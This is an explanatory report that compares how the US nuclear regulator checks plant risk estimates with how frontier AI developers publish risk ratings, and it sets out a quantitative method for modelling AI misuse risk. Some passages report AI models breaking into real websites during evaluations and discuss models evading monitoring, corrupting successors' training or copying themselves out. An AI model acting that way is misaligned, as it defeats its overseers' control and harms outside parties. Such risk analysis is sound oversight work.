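| Monticello, flooding | 40 |
| Browns Ferry, cooling valve ("low") | 100 |
| Watts Bar, flooding | 779 |

A tenfold gap between the regulator's figure and the plant's moves a finding by a whole colour, and half of the entries have a larger gap. Lochbaum concluded that the two risk models "either are not well calibrated or they are examining entirely different things", and that neither is useful for decisions until they agree more closely.

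His sample exaggerates the problem somewhat. He looked only at findings that ended up yellow or red, so he didn't count cases like Summer, where the NRC accepted the owner's lower figure and the finding ended up white. His figures also cover the added risk from one particular fault, which a single assumption can change greatly, and don't directly measure how far apart the two sides are on a plant's overall risk. Three of the four widest gaps involve floods, and the Arkansas case shows how little anyone knows about flood frequency. For something like a tube leak, the gap is closer to a factor of four.

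A speedometer is also a poor comparison because a driver can test one over a known distance, while nobody can measure a core damage frequency directly. The gaps are therefore less of a problem when the two risk models are used to prompt questions, but more of a problem for the colour bands, whose sharp boundaries suggest a precision that neither the regulator nor the plant has.

The NRC's figure is higher in every row. Lochbaum's sample would tend to produce this pattern by itself, but the pattern also fits the nuclear industry's long-standing complaint that SPAR models are conservative, meaning they err on the side of predicting core damage. The industry adds that licensees' PRAs are more detailed and that an assessment should be realistic rather than pessimistic. NRC staff told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that leaving out detail doesn't necessarily raise the risk estimate. Omitting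 a backup pump from a model makes the plant look riskier than it is, but omitting a way for a cable fire to spread makes it look safer.

Work on the NRC's side gave the industry's complaint some support on at least one point. *SPAR Model Structural Efficiencies* (Schroeder, Henry and Ma, 2013) examined failures, such as loss of cooling water, that can both shut a reactor down and disable the equipment meant to protect it. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, had agreed on a method for estimating how often these failures happen. When the Idaho laboratory applied it, the SPAR figures were typically higher than the industry's, mostly because of the rates for shared-cause failures. The NRC started separate work on whether those rates were too pessimistic. The two sides had never agreed on how to estimate them, and there was little experience to draw on,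 since the NRC's records contained no complete loss of a service water system.

### How independent is the check?

A large gap shows at least that the regulator didn't just copy the licensee's figure. Close agreement is harder to interpret, because the NRC builds its risk models partly from the licensees' models.

NRC staff benchmark SPAR models against licensees' PRAs by comparing the results, investigating the differences and narrowing them where they think it right. Zoulis (2021), in *PRA Counterpart Meeting*, told licensees that this helps SPAR models reflect actual plants, and asked them to volunteer the PRA information that much of the updating depends on. V.C. Summer went through an early version of this in May 2003, when NRC staff and contractors visited the plant and compared a draft SPAR model with the licensee's risk model (NRC, *Results of the Virgil C. Summer SDP Phase 2 Notebook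 Benchmarking Visit*). The two sides' first estimates agreed twenty years later, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because their models had already been compared.

Benchmarking can also carry a licensee's mistake over into the regulator's model, especially a mistake in the success criteria, which are the requirements for how much equipment has to work to keep the core cool and how quickly operators must act. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps that each fail one time in a hundred, for unrelated reasons. If one pump is enough, cooling fails one time in 10,000. If the core needs both, cooling fails about one time in fifty. Wrongly assuming that one pump is enough would therefore understate the chance of losing cooling about two hundredfold, and if both risk models contain that error, their totals will agree.

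SPAR models share many of these criteria with licensees' PRAs. NRC staff wrote in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models* (Dennis, Campbell and Helton, 2018) that the SPAR criteria are "largely based on" the licensees'. Licensees worked out their criteria in different ways, some from cautious design calculations and some from more realistic ones, so plants that should behave alike sometimes have different criteria for the same accident.

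The NRC has tried to do this part of the check independently. Its staff published results for Surry and Peach Bottom in 2011, a wider set of analyses in 2014, and the MELCOR simulations of the Byron plant in 2016. Dennis and colleagues then planned a study of a common type of boiling-water reactor. They wanted to know how many relief valves must open before low-pressure pumps can refill the reactor, what portable equipment can achieve, whether pumps keep working after the containment building fails or operators vent it, and whether following an accident for 24 hours is enough. For each question, they planned to try different reasonable assumptions and see how much the answer changed. They admitted that different analysts can get different answers for essentially the same reactor. This work is independent, but it covers only a handful of plants and questions, while there are 67 SPAR models.

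The NRC's estimates of human error are more clearly its own. It estimated how often the crew at Summer would lose control of the steam-driven pump, and got a figure nineteen times Dominion's. For Arkansas, it rejected Entergy's method because that method assumed ordinary working conditions, and used its own, which allows for stress, poor procedures and lack of time. These assumptions decide many disputes, and with its own risk model the NRC can change them and see the effect on the total risk estimate without asking the licensee to do it.

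An AI institute would also be tempted to borrow from the developer. The equivalent of a success criterion might be the test score at which an AI model starts to give real help to an attacker, and the developer's own threshold would be the easiest to adopt.

### Adopt the licensees' risk models, accept their results, or keep SPAR

The NRC has considered more than once whether to drop SPAR models, which borrow heavily from licensees' PRAs, and use those PRAs directly. In 2003 it reaffirmed that SPAR models, alongside operating experience and technical reviews, gave it a sound basis for independent assessments. In 2007 it decided against using licensees' PRAs because they weren't standardised and didn't support independent oversight, and because the agency would have struggled to maintain and run more than 70 of them.

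The question came up again in 2016, when senior managers worried about the annual cost of SPAR models. Staff compared three options between January and July.

**Accepting the licensees' results** was the industry's preference. A plant would run its own PRA and send the NRC the figure. The managers stopped work on this option early because they thought it would compromise the NRC's independence. The staff said that using a licensee's result without verifying it conflicts with the role of an independent regulator.

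The NRC considered running the licensees' PRAs itself, which would have let it change assumptions and see the effect on the results. Licensees use at least four different software packages, however, and staff would have needed new software, training and people. Preliminary estimates suggested that switching would cost at least as much as keeping SPAR models. Staff also expected to lose the ability to run quick studies across many plants, which depends on every SPAR model following the same conventions. Licensees showed little interest. They were reluctant to share cost details, and industry representatives worried that commercial secrets in the PRAs might leak. NRC managers thought they could handle the secrecy problem, since the agency routinely protects such information. They ended the evaluation for operating reactors, but the office responsible for new reactors said it would keep exploring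 the idea.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General found the agency's reasons for keeping its own SPAR risk models credible but its process sloppy. Two NRC offices had prepared separate cost estimates without properly consulting each other, nobody had finished the more detailed one, and the agency had not written down a formal position. The auditors warned that the agency might have to repeat the work. The NRC was under pressure to use licensees' probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). A Senate committee asked about doing so in December 2016, and in January 2017 one licensee asked the NRC to use the company's PRA whenever it differed significantly from the SPAR model and was both peer-reviewed and more detailed.

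Licensees' PRAs are usually more detailed, so the requested rule would have removed the check in many of the cases where the two sides disagree most. The auditors recommended that the NRC formally document its position with verifiable costs, and NRC management agreed.

More recent reforms have changed how many cases reach a SPAR model. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up nuclear development, directed the NRC to improve its inspections, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to cut unnecessary burdens. In March 2026 the agency approved an overhaul that would cut annual direct inspection hours at power plants by 38 percent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). Under new screening rules that followed on 18 May, inspectors use extra questions and numerical thresholds to drop minor problems early, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance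 Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's guide for licensees. Some equipment faults automatically get a green rating, such as protection against floods, earthquakes or severe weather being degraded for more than a day and less than two weeks.

None of the changes that Morgan Lewis lists would replace SPAR models with licensees' PRAs, and the new screening rules don't affect findings above green. The NRC still runs its own calculation for serious cases. The cut in inspection hours may matter more, because inspectors found the missing seals in Arkansas and noticed that the company's rescue plan depended on water pressure the plant might not have.

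## Do frontier AI developers publish risk estimates that could be checked?

Frontier AI developers publish a great deal about the dangers of their models, but almost never a probability or an expected harm that outsiders could compare with their own estimates. The NRC and Entergy, by contrast, could argue usefully about floods in Arkansas because each had a figure in the same unit.

Frontier AI developers publish information about risk in several kinds of document. A safety framework is a standing policy on how a company will judge and limit severe risks. A system card is released with a new model and describes the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes periodic risk reports that cover its models together.

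Frontier AI developers' risk documents contain many numbers, but most are test scores. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, cites an example from Anthropic's August 2026 report. On a test of how far an AI model could replace Anthropic's own researchers, an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" in the same report. That rating is a judgment, and a reader can't work it out from the score.

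### Thresholds for what an AI model can do

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons is typical. A model reaches it when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021.

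To check whether an AI model has crossed OpenAI's threshold, an outsider would need a version of it without safeguards, practice tasks that stand in for making a weapon, and two groups of novices, one of them limited to 2021 tools. In an invented example, 10 out of 100 people finish the task with the old tools and 16 out of 100 finish it with the AI model. That is a 60 percent improvement, but 84 people still fail with the model. OpenAI's definition specifies what to compare, but not how large a difference is "meaningful".

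Few outsiders could get human uplift trial results from a developer. These trials compare what people can do with and without an AI model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, reports that none of them ran such trials on the flagship models it assessed.

Google DeepMind refers to risk more directly, defining its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as uplift that leads to additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, which is what a risk model calculates. But the threshold doesn't include an amount of expected harm.

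Meta defines its thresholds by how much an AI model helps someone carry out a described attack. In one of its scenarios, small groups with low or moderate skills can reliably carry out complex laboratory work. Such a scenario is much like a path through an event tree without the probabilities. xAI relies more on benchmark scores. An outsider with the same AI model and questions could repeat those tests fairly easily, but would still not know the risk.

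Some thresholds contain numbers. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's equivalent is a doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this means AI capabilities improving twice as fast, not researchers becoming twice as productive, because the original wording could have meant either. Both figures measure the speed of research, so an outsider would still have to work out how much harm faster research causes.

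Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4. The May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. thezvi worries that the new wording covers only whether an AI model could replace scarce human experts, and leaves out other ways it might help someone develop such weapons. Anyone comparing two of the company's risk statements therefore has to check first that they are about the same danger.

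Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing. This is reasonable, since a precise threshold that measures the wrong thing could do more harm than a vague one. But precise commitments make breaches visible. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, a delay nobody could have noticed if the policy had only called for "regular" tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

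### Ratings in words

In its system cards and risk reports, Anthropic also rates the danger that remains after safeguards. Its "low" describes how much catastrophic harm the company expects, unlike OpenAI's "High", which describes what an AI model can do.

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". In April it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "Very low, but higher than for previous models". The summary of the June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 rated alignment risk, roughly the danger that an AI model acts against its developer's intentions, as "low". On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later the company raised its rating to "low".

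Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) linked the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In its September system card, Anthropic said the change reflected its increased uncertainty after those incidents. A one-word rating can't show whether the company thinks the danger has grown or is less sure of its estimate.

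Numbers make it easy to separate a company's best guess about a risk from its doubt about that guess. Suppose a company thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but sees a 1 percent chance that it has misjudged its AI models and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Its average risk estimate is then about 2 in 100,000. If an incident raises the doubt from 1 percent to 10 percent, the average rises to about 11 in 100,000, even though the best guess hasn't changed. An institute could accept the best guess and dispute the 10 percent.

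Paté-Cornell (2025) argues that verbal risk ratings often mix facts with the feelings and preferences of whoever chose the word, and that they don't allow a rational comparison of risks. A company that thinks its AI models do a lot of good may call a risk "low" when a regulator with the same evidence would call it "moderate". They would then be disagreeing about how much risk to accept, which a risk model can't settle.

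To reproduce a verbal rating, an outsider needs a definition of the word, the argument behind it and the evidence for each step. METR tried a version of this with the February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic shared non-public material with the reviewers. They concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim, which doesn't mean they thought the risk was high. They could show that the argument was weak, but the report contained no estimate whose error they could measure.

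An outsider may also lack facts that the company itself has missed. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, so anyone who checked its February ratings from the published documents would have assumed the filters were working. The total alone is a poor guide to the size of the risk, because most of the exchanges probably had nothing to do with weapons. Estimating the risk would require knowing how many did and who was asking.

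Some harms have no published rating to check. Anthropic said in its first risk report that it would concentrate on a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks. According to the blog rud.is (2026), the August report has no separate chapter, rating or threshold for cyberattacks, although cyber incidents account for much of what changed in it. thezvi finds the omission odd but can see a case for it, since a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own. Still, a government that wants to check the risk of an attack on a power company has no Anthropic rating to compare with its own figure.

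### A formula with words in it

The August report also contains the closest thing to a risk model that any of these developers has published about its own AI models. Anthropic says on its policy page that its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", and the August report does set out a calculation for misalignment. Misalignment here roughly means an AI model doing something that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

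Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in a wide range of situations, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular situations. For each, it multiplies the probability *P* that the misalignment occurs, the expected catastrophic harm *H* if it does, and the fraction *U* of that harm that the company's safeguards fail to prevent:

$$R = P_1 H_1 U_1 + P_2 H_2 U_2 + P_3 H_3 U_3$$

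This has the same form as the sum over paths in the kitchen example. The difference is in what Anthropic puts into it.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high | low | low |
| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | very low | no rating | somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | low, rated together with harm | low, rated together with probability | low |

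Anthropic concluded that these ratings made the total risk very low, then raised it to low to account for its uncertainty. thezvi notes that the total could hardly have been lower than low anyway, because Anthropic separately gave a "low" rating to the risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into an AI model, and a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts.

When a risk estimate is made by multiplying words such as "high" and "low", the result depends heavily on which numbers the words stand for. If "high" means 0.9, "low" means one in ten, and harm is expressed as a fraction of a full catastrophe, the first row comes to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. If "low" means one in a thousand, the row comes to 0.0000009, which is ten thousand times smaller. The NRC's colour scale covers only a factor of 100 between the top of green and the bottom of red. An institute with its own figure for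 this row could probably find a reading of "low" that agreed with it.

To reproduce the calculation, an outsider would need a number or range for every entry. They would also need to know how often Anthropic has seen its AI models misbehave and in how many uses, what share of the models' activity the company monitors, and how often the monitoring catches what it should. Some of this information has come out by accident. During cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three cases they broke into real websites. thezvi reports that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. The failure rate in those test runs may not apply to ordinary use inside the company, but an estimate of *U* requires this kind of count.

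The entries also depend on one another. Anthropic's central claim is that its AI models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deceive or evade the company's monitoring. The company acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one is false. The problem is the same as with the two backup generators whose fuel might be contaminated. Multiplying a low chance of severe misalignment by a low chance of missing it gives a reassuring figure, but an AI model that can hide its behaviour raises both chances. Paté-Cornell also criticises verbal ratings for not treating such dependencies systematically.

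Anthropic bases its case on eight pathways to catastrophe, such as an AI model corrupting the training data of its successors or copying itself to computers outside the company. It considers the list sufficient, but thezvi disagrees. He argues that a company will naturally have defences against the dangers it thought of, so its success against them is little evidence of how it would handle the rest. A list of scenarios drawn up by someone who hasn't seen Anthropic's would be a fairer test.

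Anthropic's formula is still an improvement, because critics can now name the entry they dispute, which they couldn't do when the company published only an overall rating. thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

### What the surveys found

Anthropic's report is unusual, and developers generally publish less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, zero means no evidence and 100 percent means the highest possible standard. The median company scored 18 percent overall.

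| Company | Overall score | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% |

Meta scored highest on risk modelling with 41 percent, followed by xAI with 31 percent, and the others scored between 4 and 29 percent. Stelling and colleagues credit xAI with publishing the only risk models in any framework, because xAI describes five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. No company published a probability or severity score for a risk model.

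Two companies have taken steps toward publishing risk estimates that could be checked. Cohere, a Canadian developer, rates likelihood and severity from low to very high, but for types of harm rather than particular scenarios. The chipmaker NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood × severity × observability, but apparently doesn't connect this definition to its risk scenarios.

No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Several gave only a severity threshold. xAI's limit for misuse is "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", while OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A nuclear regulator, by comparison, would expect a plant owner to say how often a meltdown might occur.

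Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10 percent or less on monitoring changes outside their AI models, such as attackers becoming more skilled. Those changes affect the baseline, so a company could estimate uplift correctly and still be wrong about total risk. None of the twelve set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

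The study scores written commitments, which may be better or worse than what a company does in practice. The scoring takes judgment, and it measures companies against an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study predates the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in February 2026, so Anthropic's score doesn't reflect the formula.

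The low scores probably reflect a lack of methods as much as reluctance. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk may still be under development.

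The *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, had a panel of seven outside experts grade the companies on evidence up to 3 June. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for tighter control of AI, and the panel's comments are often scathing, but the index's finding on thresholds agrees with the earlier study. Although all five developers in the table had updated their frameworks, the thresholds were still "rarely quantitative". The institute advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

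### What the rules ask for

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories agree to build risk models for each systemic risk they identify, and to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Their methods must be at least "state of the art", but the Code doesn't prescribe particular ones. The estimates can be quantitative or qualitative, so a company can give a word such as "moderate" instead of a number.

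The Code is stricter about thresholds. As METR quotes it, companies must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the AI model has not yet reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities, but risk estimates are optional. A company could therefore comply with a benchmark score and a verbal rating. However, what counts as "state of the art" changes over time. If a government institute published a working risk model that produced defensible numbers, a company might find it harder to argue that a verbal rating was the best available method.

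California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It doesn't require developers to estimate the probability of such harm.

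Even if every developer published numbers, different definitions of harm would make them hard to compare. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property could be catastrophic under California's law and xAI's definition, but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Smaller disasters are usually more common than larger ones, so OpenAI could correctly report a much lower probability than an institute that used California's threshold. The two would have to agree on a definition before comparing their estimates.

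*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. California still has to decide how detailed the published frameworks should be. The detail matters because the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The law accepts a promise to keep a risk "low", even though it is much harder to show that a company has broken that promise than a promise to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 per year.

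## How would a reference model put a number on AI risk?

A promise to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 per year is meaningful only if someone can calculate the risk. In December 2025, SaferAI, the non-profit whose researchers scored the developers' frameworks, published the most developed method for doing this, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The method has six steps: choosing scenarios, splitting each one into parts, setting a baseline, picking capability tests relevant to those parts, asking experts what a given test score implies, and combining the answers by simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

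As in a PRA, each scenario is a chain of events with a probability for each step. The main difference is that a person starts the chain on purpose, so the frequency of the initiating event depends on how many people try and how often.

### A fraud with invented numbers

When people misuse an AI model, the expected harm in a year is

$$R = N \times A \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n) \times H$$

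where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, each *p* is the chance of getting through one step after getting through the steps before it, and *H* is the harm from a successful attempt. The analyst works out *R* twice, once for attackers who get no useful help from AI and once for attackers who have the AI model. The uplift is the difference:

$$\text{uplift} = R_{\text{with AI}} - R_{\text{baseline}}$$

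Suppose 200 criminals try to trick companies into paying money into the wrong account, and each tries five times a year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) To succeed, a criminal has to learn enough about a company to make a believable request, which works half the time. An employee then has to believe the request (0.4), the company's payment checks have to miss it (0.4), and the bank has to be too slow to get the money back (0.25). The chance of success is

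$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.02,$$

or one attempt in fifty. The criminals' 1,000 attempts a year therefore lead to 20 successful frauds. At $1 million each, the expected harm is $20 million a year.

Now suppose the criminals get an AI model that is good at research and writing. The chance of preparing a believable request rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance that an employee falls for it rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The payment checks and the bank work as before, so an attempt now succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.04. Because the work is easier, 50 more criminals take it up, bringing the total to 250, and each criminal makes six attempts a year. The average theft also rises to $1.1 million. The expected harm is then 250 × 6 × 0.04 × $1.1 million, or $66 million a year, and the uplift is $46 million a year.

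| | Baseline | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 250 | 1.25 | 19% |
| Attempts each per year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 15% |
| Chance of success | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 | 58% |
| Harm per success | $1m | $1.1m | 1.1 | 8% |
| Expected yearly harm | $20m | $66m | 3.3 | 100% |

The last column divides the increase among its causes by comparing the logarithms of the multipliers, as Murray and colleagues do in the cyber study. The total more than triples, although no factor more than doubles. A reviewer who looked at the four changes separately could easily find them all unremarkable.

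An institute and a developer could argue about this table one row at a time. If the developer had evidence that AI attracts no new criminals, the institute could change 250 back to 200. The total with AI would fall to $52.8 million, and the uplift to $32.8 million.

The example assumes that every criminal gets the AI model's full help. The cyber study does the same, because Murray and colleagues judged that determined attackers could get around most safeguards. They suggest that later versions include a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If that chance were one in four, the uplift in the example would shrink to $11.5 million and the total to $31.5 million. The calculation could then account for a developer's claim that its safeguards work.

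### Choosing scenarios and splitting them into steps

Nobody can list every possible cyberattack, so the first step is to pick a representative few. Murray and colleagues sort attacks by attacker, target and method. Their scale for attackers, borrowed from RAND, an American research organisation, runs from amateurs working alone to the top units of the most capable states. This sorting gives 560 combinations. They drop the unrealistic ones, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence target, and favour attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to help with. Four cybersecurity experts helped them narrow the list to nine.

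This selection leans toward familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues accept that because their estimates cover only the next twelve months, when they expect entirely new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk. They also had to define each scenario narrowly before anyone could estimate it. The nine totals therefore don't add up to the whole risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and an institute would have to say which part of that risk its scenarios cover.

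The second step is to split each scenario into parts. The number of attackers and the number of attempts are separate parts because AI can draw in new attackers or let existing ones work faster. For the chance of success, the cyber study uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 kinds of activity, such as getting into a network or copying data out of it. A scenario includes only the activities whose failure would stop the attack.

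A risk can be split into too many steps. Narrow questions are easier for experts to answer, and the answers show where the risk comes from. But a very detailed breakdown commits the analyst to particular routes to harm and leaves out others that an expert would have allowed for when answering a broad question. Experts may also picture different mechanisms behind each small step, so the combined result may not describe any real attack. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can sensibly estimate each part, and they keep a step whole if good data exist on how often it succeeds but not on why.

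In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the work on the forum LessWrong, a reader named Fabien suspected that asking experts directly for the total yearly damage would give better forecasts than multiplying their answers to narrow questions. He reasoned that experts would then allow for effects that the multiplication misses, such as criminals crowding into a fraud that has become profitable or companies spending more on defence. SaferAI's representative replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about and cited a textbook's evidence that such questions produce better estimates, but conceded that SaferAI hadn't compared the two approaches.

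Fabien may be right about forecasting, but an institute that wants to check a developer has another reason to prefer estimating the parts separately. If the institute got $66 million from a single question and the developer got $20 million, neither would know where to start looking for the source of the disagreement. In the Arkansas dispute, the NRC and Entergy could at least start with a water pressure.

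### Setting the baseline

Murray and colleagues build the baseline mostly from past incidents, police and government reports, and surveys by security companies. Much of this evidence is two or three years old, which helps because few criminals were using AI then. A cybersecurity expert reviews each finished baseline.

They publish one baseline in full, for ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a company's files, steal copies and demand money. They assume ten criminal groups of about ten people each, and 200 attacks per group per year. The steps multiply to a success probability of 6.4 percent. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, of which $650,000 is the cost of recovery. The remaining $165,000 is the average ransom, since about 30 percent of victims pay and those who do pay about $550,000. With the cost rounded to $0.8 million, the total is

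$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million per year.}$$

A baseline like this can be checked against outside evidence. Under the assumed numbers, each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible for skilled criminals. If all of the roughly 3,000 people the authors think do this work earned about as much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The two totals agree only roughly, but the comparison would probably have revealed a tenfold error in the number of attacks.

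Murray and colleagues also tested an expert reviewer by sending him twelve probabilities to check, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons given. He objected to all three. One expert and three errors are very little evidence, but an institute could easily repeat the exercise with more people.

### From a test score to a probability

The fourth and fifth steps of SaferAI's method try to supply, for cyberattacks, the missing link between a test score and a risk.

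The fourth step is to choose the evidence. Human uplift trials and exercises in which experts try to make an AI model do harm would be the most informative, but both are expensive, and their results apply to one AI model that may soon be out of date. Murray and colleagues therefore use capability tests, which anyone can run on each new AI model. They want tests that the best AI models can't yet complete, that other researchers respect, and whose tasks resemble the step in question. Each test also needs fixed scoring and tasks that an analyst can rank by difficulty.

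The team looked at more than 20 cybersecurity tests and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. When the team ran its simulations in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks it tried, while the best published result on BountyBench was 12.5 percent, from an OpenAI system. The team uses whichever test better fits each part of a scenario, though sometimes neither fits well. For example, it uses Cybench for ransom negotiation but acknowledges that neither test is ideal.

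The fifth step is expert elicitation. An expert is given a step in the attack and a test task, and imagines an AI model that can reliably solve that task, meaning more than nine times in ten, but no harder one. The expert then estimates how likely the attacker would be to complete the step with this AI model's help, and repeats the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. In the invented fraud, the experts might say that the chance of preparing a believable request stays at 0.5 with an AI model that solves only the easiest task, rises to 0.65 with one that gets halfway up the list, and reaches 0.8 with one that solves every task. For an AI model halfway between the last two, the estimate would be about 0.72.

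AI models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, so Murray and colleagues need a rule for turning a patchy result into a single place in their difficulty ranking. The OpenAI system had solved five BountyBench tasks, and their ranks (3, 5, 29, 35 and 41) add up to 113. The ranks of the first fourteen tasks add up to 105, and including the fifteenth would take the total past 113. Murray and colleagues therefore treated the system as if it could solve the first fourteen tasks and nothing harder. An institute could use a different rule, but it would have to use the same one for every developer.

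The experts follow the IDEA protocol, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. They then discuss one another's reasoning and revise their answers in private. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to make 50 estimates twice.

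For the other eight scenarios, the cyber study instead had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, each with an invented career and outlook. A human expert checked the results for implausible figures. Most of the study's uplift estimates are therefore an AI model's judgments about how much AI models help criminals.

### Combining the estimates

The sixth step could be a single multiplication of best guesses, as in the fraud example, but that would discard everything the experts had said about their doubts. Murray and colleagues turn each answer into a probability distribution instead. For the chance of getting through a step they use a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that shows how plausible the expert finds each value. For the number of attackers or the harm in dollars they use a related curve that runs between a lower and an upper limit.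 Its mean depends on the lower limit *a*, the best guess *m* and the upper limit *b*:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Using the mean instead of an expert's best guess often changes the result. Suppose the best guess is that 250 criminals will use AI for the invented fraud, but the expert thinks the number could be as low as 100 or as high as 700. The mean is (100 + 4 × 250 + 700) / 6 = 300. Using 300 attackers instead of 250 raises the expected harm from $66 million to $79.2 million.

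A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from every curve, works out the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the result is. Each repetition takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert, because an expert who expects more attackers may also expect them to succeed more often. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers with a 2 percent chance of success and another expects 400 with a 6 percent chance. If every attacker tries once, they expect 2 and 24 successful attacks, an average of 13. Choosing an expert separately for each number would give an average of 10.

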